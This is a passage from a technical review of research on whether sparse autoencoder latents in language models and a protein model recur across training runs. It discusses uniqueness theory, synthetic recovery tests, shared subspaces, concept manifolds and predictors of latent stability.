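It also assumes that, for any latent, two random inputs have some chance of sharing that latent and no other. A dictionary with a "labrador" latent that fires only alongside a "dog" latent violates this assumption. Another assumption had to be strengthened after the conference had accepted the paper, when the proof was checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. It now requires the latent values for each active set to fill out a region with positive volume.

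Nelson and colleagues also show that latent activations can differ between runs even when the runs learn the same dictionary. In their construction, four decoder vectors lie in one plane, and either of two pairs can reconstruct any point in it. Two runs could learn all four vectors and still activate different latents on the same input. This dictionary fails the spark condition for *k* = 2 or more because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent.

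Hillar and Sommer's theorem also assumes that *k* is known, but for real activations it isn't. The number of latents that a BatchTopK SAE uses varies widely from input to input, which suggests that there may be no single correct *k*. When Song and colleagues tried values from 20 to 640 on Pythia-160m, agreement between TopK runs was highest at 20, the smallest value, so the peak could be at an even smaller *k*. On Gemma 2 2B, agreement was highest at 80.

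### Recovering known directions from synthetic data

With synthetic data, researchers can choose the true directions and see whether training finds them. In the best case they tested, Song and colleagues drew 16 random directions in eight dimensions, built each of 50,000 data points from three of them with random strengths, and trained SAEs with 16 latents and *k* = 3. Recovery is the PW-MCC between the learned directions and the true ones, and agreement is the PW-MCC between two runs.

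TopK reached a recovery of 0.97 with about a twentieth of the 940,800 points in the theorem's witness set. The standard SAE reached 0.63, which is close to chance, since matching 16 random directions with 16 others in eight dimensions gives a mean absolute cosine of roughly 0.6. It seems to have learned almost nothing about the true directions, so the comparison may reflect its settings more than a general weakness of L1 penalties.

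The table sets this result beside harder tests, all with TopK-style SAEs trained at the correct *k*.

| Test | True directions | Latents | Active per input | Recovery | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, matched width | 16 | 16 | 3 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| Song and colleagues, too many latents | 80 | 160 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Song and colleagues, too few latents | 800 | 80 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
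| Wang and colleagues, unequal frequencies | 100 | 100 | 5 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Nelson and colleagues, large dictionary | 4,096 | 4,096 | 40 | not reported | 0.61 |

When there are twice as many latents as true directions, recovery is 0.95 but agreement across runs is 0.77. Song and colleagues attribute this gap to several latents matching one true direction about equally well, with different runs settling on different ones. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because recovery averages over the 80 best-matched latents while agreement averages over all 160. If those 80 agreed across runs at 0.95, an average of 0.59 among the other 80 would bring overall agreement down to 0.77.

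A recovery of 0.75 looks better than it is when there are a tenth as many latents as directions. Song and colleagues list 20 dimensions for their tests with this ratio, and in 20 dimensions a random direction already has an absolute cosine of about 0.67 with the closest of 800 others.

They also divided the 800 directions into equal groups and built each data point from directions in a single group. Increasing the number of groups from 1 to 100 raised agreement between runs from 0.62 to 0.67 but left recovery at about 0.74. Structure in the data can therefore make runs more alike without helping them recover the true directions.

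Common features get more latents than rare ones. In another test, Song and colleagues made ten groups of 80 directions, with the most common group ten times as frequent as the rarest, and trained an SAE with 80 latents. The number of latents matched to a group grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.34. By that rule, about 36 latents go to the most common group and one or two to the rarest. One SAE width can therefore be too narrow for rare features and wide enough, or too wide, for common ones.

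The test by Wang and colleagues distinguishes failed training from non-uniqueness. It uses 100,000 data points and 100 directions in 80 dimensions, with frequencies falling steeply from the first direction to the last. An ordinary TopK SAE with the right width and the right *k* had a recovery of 0.48 and a reconstruction error of 0.026. On the same data, their SAE with ordered latents had a recovery of 0.81 and an error of 0.007. The ordinary SAE had therefore not reached the best solution, whether or not that solution is unique. In a smaller test modelled on the one by Song and colleagues, with nearly equal frequencies, both kinds of SAE had a recovery of about 0.9.

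The ordinary runs also matched one another (0.57) more closely than they matched the ground truth (0.48). Song and colleagues found in their own tests that agreement between runs was a lower bound on recovery, and they recommend using it as a proxy when the ground truth is unknown. The bound fails here because different runs can contain the same errors.

The 0.61 in the last row is low mainly because TopK latents can only be positive, while Nelson and colleagues gave the true directions both positive and negative strengths. An SAE with 4,096 latents therefore can't cover both signs of 4,096 directions. Letting latents go negative raised agreement to 0.94 at the same width. The ordinary linear encoder accounted for much of the remaining error.

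Song and colleagues also varied *k* on data with 40 directions in eight dimensions and eight active at a time. Recovery peaked at *k* = 8, fell sharply below it and declined slowly above it, so they suggest erring towards a *k* 1.2 to 1.5 times the best guess of the number of active directions. The uniqueness theorem cannot explain this peak, because it would require a spark above 16 and the maximum in eight dimensions is 9. Exact reconstruction with *k* = 8 also places almost no constraint on the dictionary, since any eight independent latents can reconstruct any point in eight dimensions.

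### What optimal dictionaries look like on other data

The theorem of Hillar and Sommer and the synthetic tests concern data generated by a sparse dictionary. Nobody knows whether a language model's activations are generated this way. The theorem by Nelson and colleagues doesn't assume this, but it requires two SAEs that already reconstruct the data well. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) also drops the assumption and works out what an optimal dictionary must look like on any data. It studies the L1 objective with unit-length decoder vectors, and lets the latent values be any non-negative numbers instead of requiring an encoder to compute them.

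His main condition relates the angle between two decoder vectors to when the latents fire. For latents 1 and 2, with $\bar z_2$ for the average of $z_2$ over all inputs, it is

$$\min_{z_1=0}\frac{z_2}{\bar z_2} - 1 \;\;\le\;\; -\cos\theta_{12} \;\;\le\;\; \max_{z_1=0}\frac{z_2}{\bar z_2} - 1,$$

where the minimum and maximum run over inputs on which latent 1 is off. If latent 2 is sometimes off on those inputs and sometimes at least twice its average, the range covers every possible cosine, and the pair can be stable at any angle.

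If latent 1 stands for dogs and latent 2 for labradors, the labrador latent is off whenever the dog latent is off, so both ends of the range equal −1. The cosine must then be exactly 1, which would make the two decoder vectors identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a general latent and a specific one that fires only alongside it. It can instead have a separate latent for each breed, or a general latent that doesn't fire on labradors, which is absorption. Both arrangements result from the objective, even if the model represents "dog" and "labrador" as separate directions.

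The problem remains if the dictionary has no labrador latent, because a similar condition on the reconstruction error forces the dog latent's decoder vector to tilt towards the labrador direction. The best dictionary can thus lack a "dog" direction that exists in the model.

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an L1 SAE trained on web text at one layer of GPT-2 small. He found no violations among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, which form about 14 million ordered pairs. He did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on code, typically because one latent fired only when another did. A dictionary that is optimal for one collection of text may not be optimal for another, so a unique solution would be unique only relative to the training text. Passing the test on the training text is weak evidence that a dictionary is the best one, because every local optimum satisfies the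 condition and two quite different runs could both pass.

In the same theory, the optimal dictionary can violate the spark condition. If the data vary along a single direction and the variable is above its minimum on more than half of inputs, the optimal dictionary represents the variable with two latents pointing in opposite directions. Opposite vectors are linearly dependent, so the spark is 2 and the condition fails for every *k*. The two latents are still not interchangeable, because their activations can't be negative. Hillar and Sommer's theorem allows negative coefficients, so it doesn't take this into account.

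Dorrell also shows that if the dictionary is wide enough, the problem can be rewritten as a convex one, in which every local optimum is global. For *N* data points, *N*(*N* + 1)/2 latents are enough, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ for a billion tokens.

One optimal solution at that width has a latent for every data point, because replacing two latents with one lowers the L1 penalty. In the two-latent example, the penalty for reconstructing (5, 4) is 2 + 5 = 7, but a single latent pointing straight at (5, 4) would reduce it to the vector's length, √41 ≈ 6.4. Points on the same ray from the decoder offset can share a latent, and points very close to the offset need none. Widening an L1 dictionary can therefore keep splitting latents until each ray of data has its own, and the optimum at that width is closer to a list of the training data than to a list of features.

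## Run-specific latents that span the same subspace

Two runs can have no latents in common and still describe the activations equally well. In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, one run might learn them at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and another at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each vector is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other run, so its best cosine is 0.5, and no latent has a match at a cut-off of 0.7.

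Both runs can still reconstruct every point in the plane. To write the unit vector at 30 degrees, the first run adds 1.155 times its vector at 0 degrees to 0.577 times its vector at 120 degrees. The second run adds 1.155 times its vector at 60 degrees to 0.577 times its vector at 300 degrees. Both reconstructions are exact and use two latents whose activations sum to 1.73, so they have the same reconstruction loss and sparsity.

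Other inputs can favour one dictionary over the other. For the unit vector at 0 degrees, the first run needs one latent with an activation of 1, while the second needs two, each with an activation of 1. If the data are spread evenly over all angles, these differences cancel out. If most of the data lie near 0, 120 and 240 degrees, an L1 penalty favours the first dictionary, but the training objective of a TopK SAE with *k* = 2 still favours neither.

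What the two runs share is the subspace, meaning all the vectors that weighted sums of their decoder vectors can reach. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, express this freedom in one line of algebra. If the columns of *D* are perpendicular unit vectors, then for any rotation *Q*

$$D z = (D Q^\top)(Q z),$$

so rotating the decoder vectors and the latent values together leaves the output unchanged. An SAE has slightly less freedom, because *Qz* can contain negative values and its latents can't be negative. That is also why it needs three latents to cover a plane instead of two.

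### Subspaces in GPT-2 dictionaries

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in their 96 GPT-2 dictionaries. They began by asking how many dimensions the run-specific latents occupy. Put the decoder vectors of a set of latents side by side as the columns of a matrix *X*. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each, and the singular value σ is the square root of that amount. The effective rank is

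$$\text{ER}(X) = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Bigr), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

If *n* singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is *n*. For the three vectors in the plane, it is 2, regardless of the dimension of the space containing the plane.

Effective rank also depends on how many vectors the set contains. A set of 768 random directions in 768 dimensions has an effective rank of about 0.8 times 768, and smaller sets have lower effective ranks. The researchers therefore cut every set to the size of the smallest one before comparing them.

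| Matches in the 95 other runs | Effective rank ÷ 768 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.587 | 451 |
| At most 4 | 0.649 | 498 |
| At least 91 | 0.808 | 621 |
| All 95 | 0.804 | 617 |

Run-specific latents occupy fewer dimensions than the same number of stable latents, but they still take up 451 to 498 dimensions, well over half of the space.

The next question is whether run-specific latents from different runs occupy the same dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues took the run-specific decoder vectors of run *a*, found their top *r* singular directions, and measured how much of run *s*'s run-specific vectors lies within them:

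$$\text{EV}^{(a \to s)}(r) = \frac{\lVert P^{(a)}_r X^{(s)} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{(s)} \rVert_F^2}.$$

Here $P^{(a)}_r$ projects onto run *a*'s top *r* directions, and the squared norm is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the plane example, the score is 1 at *r* = 2 even though no latents match. In GPT-2, run *a*'s top directions account for the run-specific vectors of other runs almost as well as those runs' own top directions do. The same holds for stable latents.

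High overlap is easier to get in large subspaces. On average, a random 451-dimensional subspace contains 59% of the squared length of any vector in GPT-2's activation space. The published comparison uses each run's own directions as the baseline, and adding a curve for random directions, or for the directions of the stable latents, would make it more informative. If the stable latents' top directions gave equally high overlap, the overlap would reflect the general shape of the activations rather than a region particular to run-specific latents.

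A classifier provides evidence that run-specific latents lie in a distinctive region, even when their individual directions don't recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a logistic regression on one run's decoder vectors to predict which latents are run-specific, then applied it to another run. Its F1 score was about the same in both runs. It levelled off at about 0.73 for latents with no match in any other run, and at 0.67 for those with a match in at most nine. If a tenth of the latents were run-specific, labelling every latent run-specific would score about 0.18.

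Theory gives some reason to expect this. Nelson and colleagues show in a lemma that if the subspaces used by different active sets are well separated, two SAEs with low reconstruction error must use similar subspaces for the same region of the data.

### A synthetic block of low-rank features

To test whether a shared subspace is enough to produce run-specific latents, Gerasimov and colleagues built data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty are generic, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each data point is the sum of eight directions with strength 1. They then trained TopK SAEs with *k* = 8 from several seeds.

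Latents for the 80 generic directions reappeared in nearly every run and matched the true directions almost exactly. Latents for the 20 directions in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Other choices of *k* and of the block's dimension gave the same difference. The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to the block, because 20 directions in one plane violate its spark condition.

Rotation within the plane can't by itself explain a figure as low as 25%. If four latents are spaced evenly around a plane, every direction in it is within 45 degrees of one of them, a cosine of at least 0.707. With 20 latents scattered at random in the plane, a given direction would have a match above 0.7 in another run about 99.7% of the time. If the experiment used the paper's usual cut-off, most of the learned latents must point partly out of the plane and mix in other features. The reported overlap fits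 this reading, since it is clearly higher than for random subspaces but lower than the complete overlap expected if the latents stayed in the plane.

In a larger subspace, rotation alone is enough to leave most latents without a match in another run. If 20 latents pointed in random directions within ten dimensions, a given direction would have a match above 0.7 only about 15% of the time. GPT-2's run-specific latents occupy hundreds of dimensions, so this explanation is more plausible for them than for the toy model that illustrates it.

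In a follow-up test on the synthetic data, the researchers checked whether the 20 true directions could be recovered at all. They took inputs on which exactly one run-specific latent fired and subtracted the stable latents' contribution, which leaves roughly one true direction from the plane. They then sorted the remainders into 20 clusters and replaced the run-specific decoder vectors with the cluster centres. The new vectors were much closer to the true directions but did not match them exactly. When the researchers froze these vectors and retrained the encoder, explained variance did not improve. The data therefore contained the information needed to find the directions, but finding them would have done little to reduce the training loss.

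Gerasimov and colleagues claim only that this mechanism is sufficient to produce run-specific latents. Their results do not prove that it produces all of them in a real model. The 42% and 30% overlaps on Pythia and Llama could also be partly due to training that stopped at a poor solution.

### One dominant direction, rebuilt differently each time

The dictionary can be undetermined even along a single direction. In many language models, a few extremely large values, called massive activations, put most of the variance along one direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this component held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

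Suppose this direction is (1, 0, 0) and an input has strength 5 along it. One latent pointing the same way can reconstruct this component with an activation of 5. Two latents at (0.5, 0.866, 0) and (0.5, −0.866, 0), each with an activation of 5, can also reconstruct it because their second coordinates cancel. Another run could use (0.5, 0, 0.866) and (0.5, 0, −0.866), each of which has a cosine of 0.25 with either latent in the first pair. The two pairs span different planes that share only the original direction, so even a comparison of subspaces would find just partial agreement.

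A TopK SAE's training objective does not favor any of these three solutions as long as *k* is large enough to allow them. An L1 penalty would be 5 for the single latent and 10 for either pair.

In each model, Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 latents that pointed partly along the dominant direction, about 1% of the live latents. At most 2.6% of them had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run. Five of the ten dictionaries also had one or two latents that pointed almost exactly along the dominant direction, and these recurred in every run.

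Adding an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 raised the share of latents with a match in another run from 6.4% to 94.9% among the 50 whose removal most damaged the model's predictions. Sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. The number of leaning latents rose from 65 to 1,307 per run, so aligned latents did not simply replace them, and the share of leaning latents that recurred rose from 3% to 72%. The penalty seems to have made the runs split up the activations in the same way, but it did not stop the splitting.

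This helps explain why L1 dictionaries agree more closely than TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, but it accounts for few of the run-specific latents overall. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the SAE's input, the share of all latents with a match stayed between 44% and 68%.

### Concepts that form curves

A circle, such as the disputed one for the days of the week, plausibly lies in a shared plane with no preferred axes. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that manifolds, which are smooth shapes such as curves or surfaces, explain part of the instability between runs. Several sets of latents can cover the same manifold equally well, so different starting weights may lead to different but equally valid sets.

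They describe three ways an SAE can represent a manifold:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the shape, and the same group fires at every point on it.
- **Shattering:** each latent fires only on its own patch of the shape.
- **Dilution:** many latents cover overlapping patches, several fire at once, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

Shattering and dilution fix neither the number of latents nor their angles. For points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, the average sum of activations is 1.65 with three evenly spaced latents, 1.10 with six and 1.02 with twelve. Adding latents therefore lowers the L1 penalty, but by less as their number grows. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found that SAEs could lower their loss slightly in this way in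 a toy experiment on a circle, and they point out that the extra latents may leave fewer for rarer features.

The main experiment by Bhalla and colleagues uses layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote or collected prompts in which one property varies, such as temperature, age, colour, day or year, and recorded the activations at the last token. The activations formed smooth shapes. Moving an activation gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, also changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shapes affect what the model does.

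The researchers then trained SAEs of five types on 500 million tokens, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For each shape, they repeatedly selected the latent whose decoder vector explained the most remaining variance, and measured how well the selected latents alone reconstructed the shape. With capture, reconstruction would stop improving once the number of latents reached the number of dimensions the shape occupies, or slightly later, because nonnegative latents need at least *r* + 1 decoder vectors to cover an *r*-dimensional subspace. But reconstruction kept improving well past that number, which the researchers interpret as dilution. On the shape formed by years, for instance, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others tracked the decade.

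In a synthetic test, they summed four shapes at a time from a collection of 48 in 128 dimensions and trained TopK SAEs with *k* (the number of active latents) between 3 and 25. Capture was best near *k* = 4, and larger values led to dilution. This fits the finding that raising *k* lowers agreement between runs, although the test did not compare seeds.

Bhalla and colleagues compared trained SAEs of different types and settings. Using optimal transport to match them, they found weak agreement between decoder vectors and only slightly more between activations on random text. Activations agreed strongly on inputs from a single shape, and they conclude that SAEs preserve the shape but not the individual latents. Some of that agreement is expected, because only one property varies across those inputs and any SAE that reconstructs them well must preserve their arrangement.

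This account would explain instability between seeds, but the experiment doesn't establish how much of that instability comes from curved concepts. Many of GPT-2's run-specific latents fire on word fragments, which don't obviously form curves the way temperatures and years do. Testing the link would require finding run-specific latents that fire along a known curve and checking whether another run's latents cover the same curve.

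## What distinguishes stable latents from run-specific ones

Gerasimov and colleagues used their 96 GPT-2 runs to compare stable latents, which recur in nearly every run, with run-specific ones, which recur in almost none. The two groups differ in how often they fire, what text triggers them and how much of the reconstruction depends on them. They overlap on most of these measures, so no single measure can reliably show whether an individual latent is stable.

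### How often they fire, and on what

On held-out text, stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and run-specific latents on 0.18%. Given the sizes of the two groups, over half of the 64 latents active on a typical token are stable and only two or three are run-specific. Stable latents are also more likely to have very high average activations when they fire.

Paulo and Belrose found a less regular relation between firing frequency and stability on Pythia-160m. For one of their nine runs, they compared how often each latent fired over 10 million tokens with its average similarity to its partners in the other eight. The latents that fire most often have a counterpart in all eight runs, and those that fire least often have none. In between, the trend reverses, and many latents without a counterpart fire more often than typical latents that have one in every run. A difference in average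 frequency, like the one on GPT-2, can't show this reversal.

Gerasimov and colleagues also measured how varied a latent's triggers are. If π(*v*) is the share of a latent's firings that occur on token *v*, the token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v) \ln \pi(v).$$

A latent that fires on a single token has a token entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on 100 different tokens has an entropy of 4.6. Stable and run-specific latents both include a low-entropy cluster and a high-entropy cluster. Run-specific latents range from punctuation and formatting to short word fragments, while stable latents range from single words and close synonyms to concepts that many different words can express.

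Stable latents are also much more likely to have a close decoder match in a dictionary trained on the next layer of GPT-2. This suggests that the model tends to carry the directions that recur across runs forward from layer to layer.

### Whether run-specific latents are interpretable

To explain a latent automatically, researchers show a language model some texts that activate the latent and ask for a short description. In a separate prompt, they give the model only the description and ask which texts in a new set activate the latent. The detection score is the share of correct answers.

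Paulo and Belrose used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to explain every latent in two of their Pythia dictionaries. They scored each explanation on 100 texts that activate the latent and 100 that don't, so guessing scores 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and half of the explanations scored between 0.62 and 0.80. Explanations score higher on average for latents shared by more runs, but many explanations of latents that appear in only one run also score well.

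One such latent fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scores 0.865. The explanation of its partner in the other run (cosine similarity only 0.10) describes single characters or short groups of characters inside longer words and scores 0.56. Another latent, for definite articles and other common words in legal text, scores 0.91, while its partner (cosine 0.27) seems to fire on punctuation and short connecting words and scores 0.46. Paulo and Belrose picked these pairs for having a high score in the first run and a low one in the second, so the pairs aren't typical. They do show that a latent a person can readily understand can appear in one run and be absent from another.

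Gerasimov and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to write and score the explanations of GPT-2 latents. Stable latents were about 4.5 times as likely as run-specific ones to get a perfect score. The absolute scores are hard to interpret because each is based on only 14 texts, 12 of which the researchers chose for the latent's activation. If the latent fires in all 12, a model that always answers yes scores at least 0.86.

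The wording of the explanations differs more clearly. The table shows how often some keywords appear in explanations with a detection score above 0.7, with latents grouped by the share of other runs in which they have a match.

| Keyword | Under 5% of runs (1,020 latents) | 5–10% (220) | 90–95% (1,053) | 95% or more (6,547) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| substring | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| starting | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
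| letter | 10.8% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| phrase | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| construction | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.6% | 6.0% |

Explanations of run-specific latents often describe spelling, such as words that contain "cran" ("cranberries", "cranium"). Explanations of stable latents more often describe how words work in a sentence, such as reflexive pronouns or negations like "no longer". The contrast fades quickly once a latent recurs in even a few runs. Among latents with a match in 5% to 10% of runs, the words "substring" and "phrase" are equally common in explanations.

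The same researchers then tested whether GPT-5 could tell a latent's group from the wording of its explanation alone. They showed it 50 explanations from each group, labelled only 0 and 1, and asked it to label another 100. It got 88% right. Calling a latent run-specific whenever its explanation contains "substring", and stable otherwise, would get about 64% right, given the frequencies in the table.

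The dictionary has between 1,300 and 1,650 run-specific latents, and the table includes 1,020 of them, so most have an explanation that passes the lenient 0.7 cut-off. Some of the gap in perfect scores may also come from the scoring model, since language models read tokens rather than letters and may apply spelling rules badly.

Whole dictionaries can also become more consistent across runs without becoming more interpretable. In the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, more training data steadily raised the share of latents that matched the reference run but did not consistently raise explanation scores.

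### What the model loses without them

To measure how much each group contributes, Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents in bulk from the GPT-2 dictionaries:

1. Choose *N* stable latents at random and set their values to zero on every token.
2. Decode the remaining values and measure the explained variance of this reconstruction.
3. Put the reconstruction back into GPT-2 in place of the original activations and measure the next-token loss, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well.
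4. Repeat with 4*N* run-specific latents, and average each result over ten random draws.

The factor of four more than compensates for the lower firing rate of run-specific latents, because 4*N* latents that fire on 0.18% of tokens produce about 1.6 times as many firings as *N* latents that fire on 0.44%. The researchers also ran a version that rescales each reconstruction to the length it had before the removal, so that a shorter vector can't account for the damage.

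Removing the run-specific latents barely changed the explained variance and raised the loss only modestly. Removing a quarter as many stable latents worsened both measures far more. A dictionary has at most about 1,650 run-specific latents, so this second test removed at most about 400 stable latents, or roughly 5% of them. A typical run-specific latent therefore matters much less than a typical stable one for reconstructing and predicting ordinary text.

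The test does not rule out that some rare latents matter a great deal. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 100,000, and removing it raises the loss by 5 on each of those tokens, enough to ruin the predictions there. The average loss would rise by only 0.00005. Averaging over random sets of latents makes such an effect even harder to detect. An auditor looking for a capability the model seldom uses would need to measure the effect on the few inputs where the latent fires.

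Delisle and Tan zeroed latents one at a time and ranked them by how much the model's loss rose. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Across the whole dictionary, a latent's effect on loss was only weakly related to whether it recurred, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.19 in all ten models they tested.

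The top-ranked latents mostly point partly along the dominant activation direction. Their parts outside that direction cancel one another, so removing one latent leaves the others' parts uncancelled. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that lies outside the dominant direction, and this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole latent. The loss therefore measures how much the dictionary depends on the latent, and isn't evidence that GPT-2 itself uses the latent's direction as a unit.

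When they left the leaning latents out of the ranking, the most important latents recurred more often than the average latent. The two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction holds less of the variance, needed no correction, and their top 50 latents had matches 87% and 92% of the time. So apart from the leaning latents, the results agree with the masking test. Gerasimov and colleagues may have avoided the problem by normalising the activations before training, which Delisle and Tan found to reduce the effect in some published dictionaries.

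Directions that rarely recur across runs can still be worth learning. When Gerasimov and colleagues initialized an SAE with latents that recur often and trained it further, some of those latents drifted to directions that recur less.

### Predicting recurrence from a single run

Estimating a reappearance probability takes many runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether measurements on one dictionary could replace them. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents and *k* = 64 on the middle layer of Pythia-70m, using three seeds and the same data order. They called a latent stable if it had a decoder match of at least 0.7 in both other runs and unstable if it had one in neither, and dropped latents with a match in only one. They also dropped latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, so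 that a classifier couldn't succeed just by spotting dead latents.

Their best single measurement, neighbour crowding, is the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_{10}(i)} \cos(d_i, d_j).$$

A logistic regression then combined crowding with five other statistics. Its score is the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1.

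| Statistic | What it measures | AUROC alone | Loss when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | Average cosine with the ten nearest decoder vectors | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Reconstruction contribution | Rise in squared error without the latent, on tokens where it fires | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Mean activation | Average value when it fires | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Encoder norm | Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 | 0.009 |
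| Firing frequency | Share of tokens on which it fires | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder offset | The latent's constant term in the encoder | 0.545 | 0.004 |

All six statistics together reach an AUROC of 0.869, which is 0.259 higher than firing frequency alone. Frequency was the natural baseline because Song and colleagues had linked it to agreement between runs. On GPT-2 small, frequency alone does no better than chance, at 0.494. That fits the irregular pattern on Pythia. The AUROC of a single statistic depends only on rank order, so a trend that reverses partway cancels out. The minimum of 100 firings also removes the rarest latents, which are most likely to lack a match.

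Lim and colleagues had expected isolated latents to be more stable than crowded ones, because every run would have to find an isolated direction but could place latents differently in a crowded region. They found the opposite and offer two explanations. Crowded regions might hold important concepts to which every run devotes several latents, while isolated latents could be left over from the random initialization. Alternatively, a crowded latent might pass the 0.7 cut-off simply because some latent in the other run points roughly the same way.

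They tested the second explanation by comparing when matched latents fire. The median correlation between the activations of a stable latent and its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Agreement was highest among the most crowded latents, so these matches are not arbitrary neighbours. As another control, they rotated the other run's dictionary at random and labelled the latents with the highest remaining similarity as stable. Crowding predicted those labels at chance (0.501). The whole classifier also scored 0.5 when the labels were shuffled.

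The first explanation has some support from geometry. In 512 dimensions, a decoder vector that still points in a random direction has an average cosine of only about 0.15 with its ten nearest neighbours among 8,192 random ones. Latents that training has barely moved would therefore look isolated and also lack a match in other runs. Nobody has tested how much of the effect comes from these latents.

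These results are consistent with the lower effective rank of run-specific latents on GPT-2, because a set of latents can occupy fewer dimensions than another and still have no close neighbours.

Stability labels based on two other runs are fairly noisy, because a latent with a 70% chance of a match in each run has a 49% chance of matching in both and counting as stable. With five runs at 500 million tokens, the gain over frequency rose from 0.265 to 0.291, so noise in the three-run labels probably lowered the measured gain.

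The classifier transfers well between dictionaries trained for the same length of time. The table gives its AUROC on each target after training on Pythia-70m, with the six statistics rescaled using that target's own averages and spreads. The last column gives the AUROC of a classifier trained on the target's own labels.

| Target model | Training tokens | Trained on Pythia-70m | Trained on the target |
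|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 1 billion | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| Pythia-410m | 500 million | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| GPT-2 small | 500 million | 0.772 | 0.823 |

Rescaling is necessary on GPT-2. With the scale from Pythia-70m, the AUROC is 0.414, worse than chance, because the reconstruction contribution varies 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70m and outweighs the other statistics.

Transfer between stages of training is much weaker. A classifier fitted at 50 million tokens scores 0.937 on latents from that stage but only 0.697 on latents from 1 billion tokens. Rescaling lowers the second score to 0.630, barely above frequency alone. Only 15% of the labelled latents are stable at 50 million tokens, compared with 76% at 1 billion. Early in training, many latents may lack a match because they are still moving, while those without a match later may have settled in different places. Using the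 classifier on a long training run would require labels from several runs of similar length.

All of these SAEs use TopK, and every run saw the data in the same order, so the results may not hold for L1 SAEs or for runs with different data orders. At *k* = 256, where 69% of the latents were dead and only 3.4% of all latents were stable, the AUROC fell to 0.708.

### Recurrence and known concepts in a protein model

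Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model's activations, but biologists have annotated proteins in detail. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, used these annotations to test recurrence on Boltz-1, an open model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. They trained TopK SAEs with 2,048 latents on three seeds. They define a latent's stability as its average decoder cosine with its one-to-one matches in the other two runs, a number between 0 and 1.

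One study found the latent that best detected each of 35 annotated concepts in each of 21 layers. It scored detection by F1, which combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of the concept's occurrences that the latent detects. Across these 735 latents, stability and F1 had a rank correlation of 0.51.

Most of that correlation comes from differences between types of concept. The best latents for amino-acid identity had an average F1 of 0.84, and 56% recurred in both other runs (with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7). For secondary structure, such as helices, the average F1 was 0.67 and 16% recurred. For annotated functions, the figures were 0.21 and 15%. Within each type, the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.19. Stability therefore indicates whether a latent represents an easy type of concept, but only weakly indicates how well the latent represents that concept.

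Jedryszek and Crook then tested whether stability could save money on interpretation. They gave a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) five stretches of protein, four from places where a latent fires and one intruder, and asked it to find the intruder. A latent passed if the model was right at least half the time, against 20% by chance. Of 141 latents with low to moderate firing rates in the middle layer, 17 passed. Nine of the 17 latents with a stability of at least 0.5 passed, so testing only those would have taken 1.9 tests per pass instead of 8.3.

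Residue precision predicted which latents passed better than stability did. It is the share of a latent's firings that fall on its most common amino acid, and it can be computed from a single run. The 17 latents with the highest residue precision included 12 that passed, while the 17 most stable included nine. Average precision, which summarises the whole ranking and equals 1 if all passing latents come first, was 0.77 for residue precision and 0.40 for stability. Training two more SAEs to measure stability would probably also cost more than testing all 141 latents, which cost about $29.

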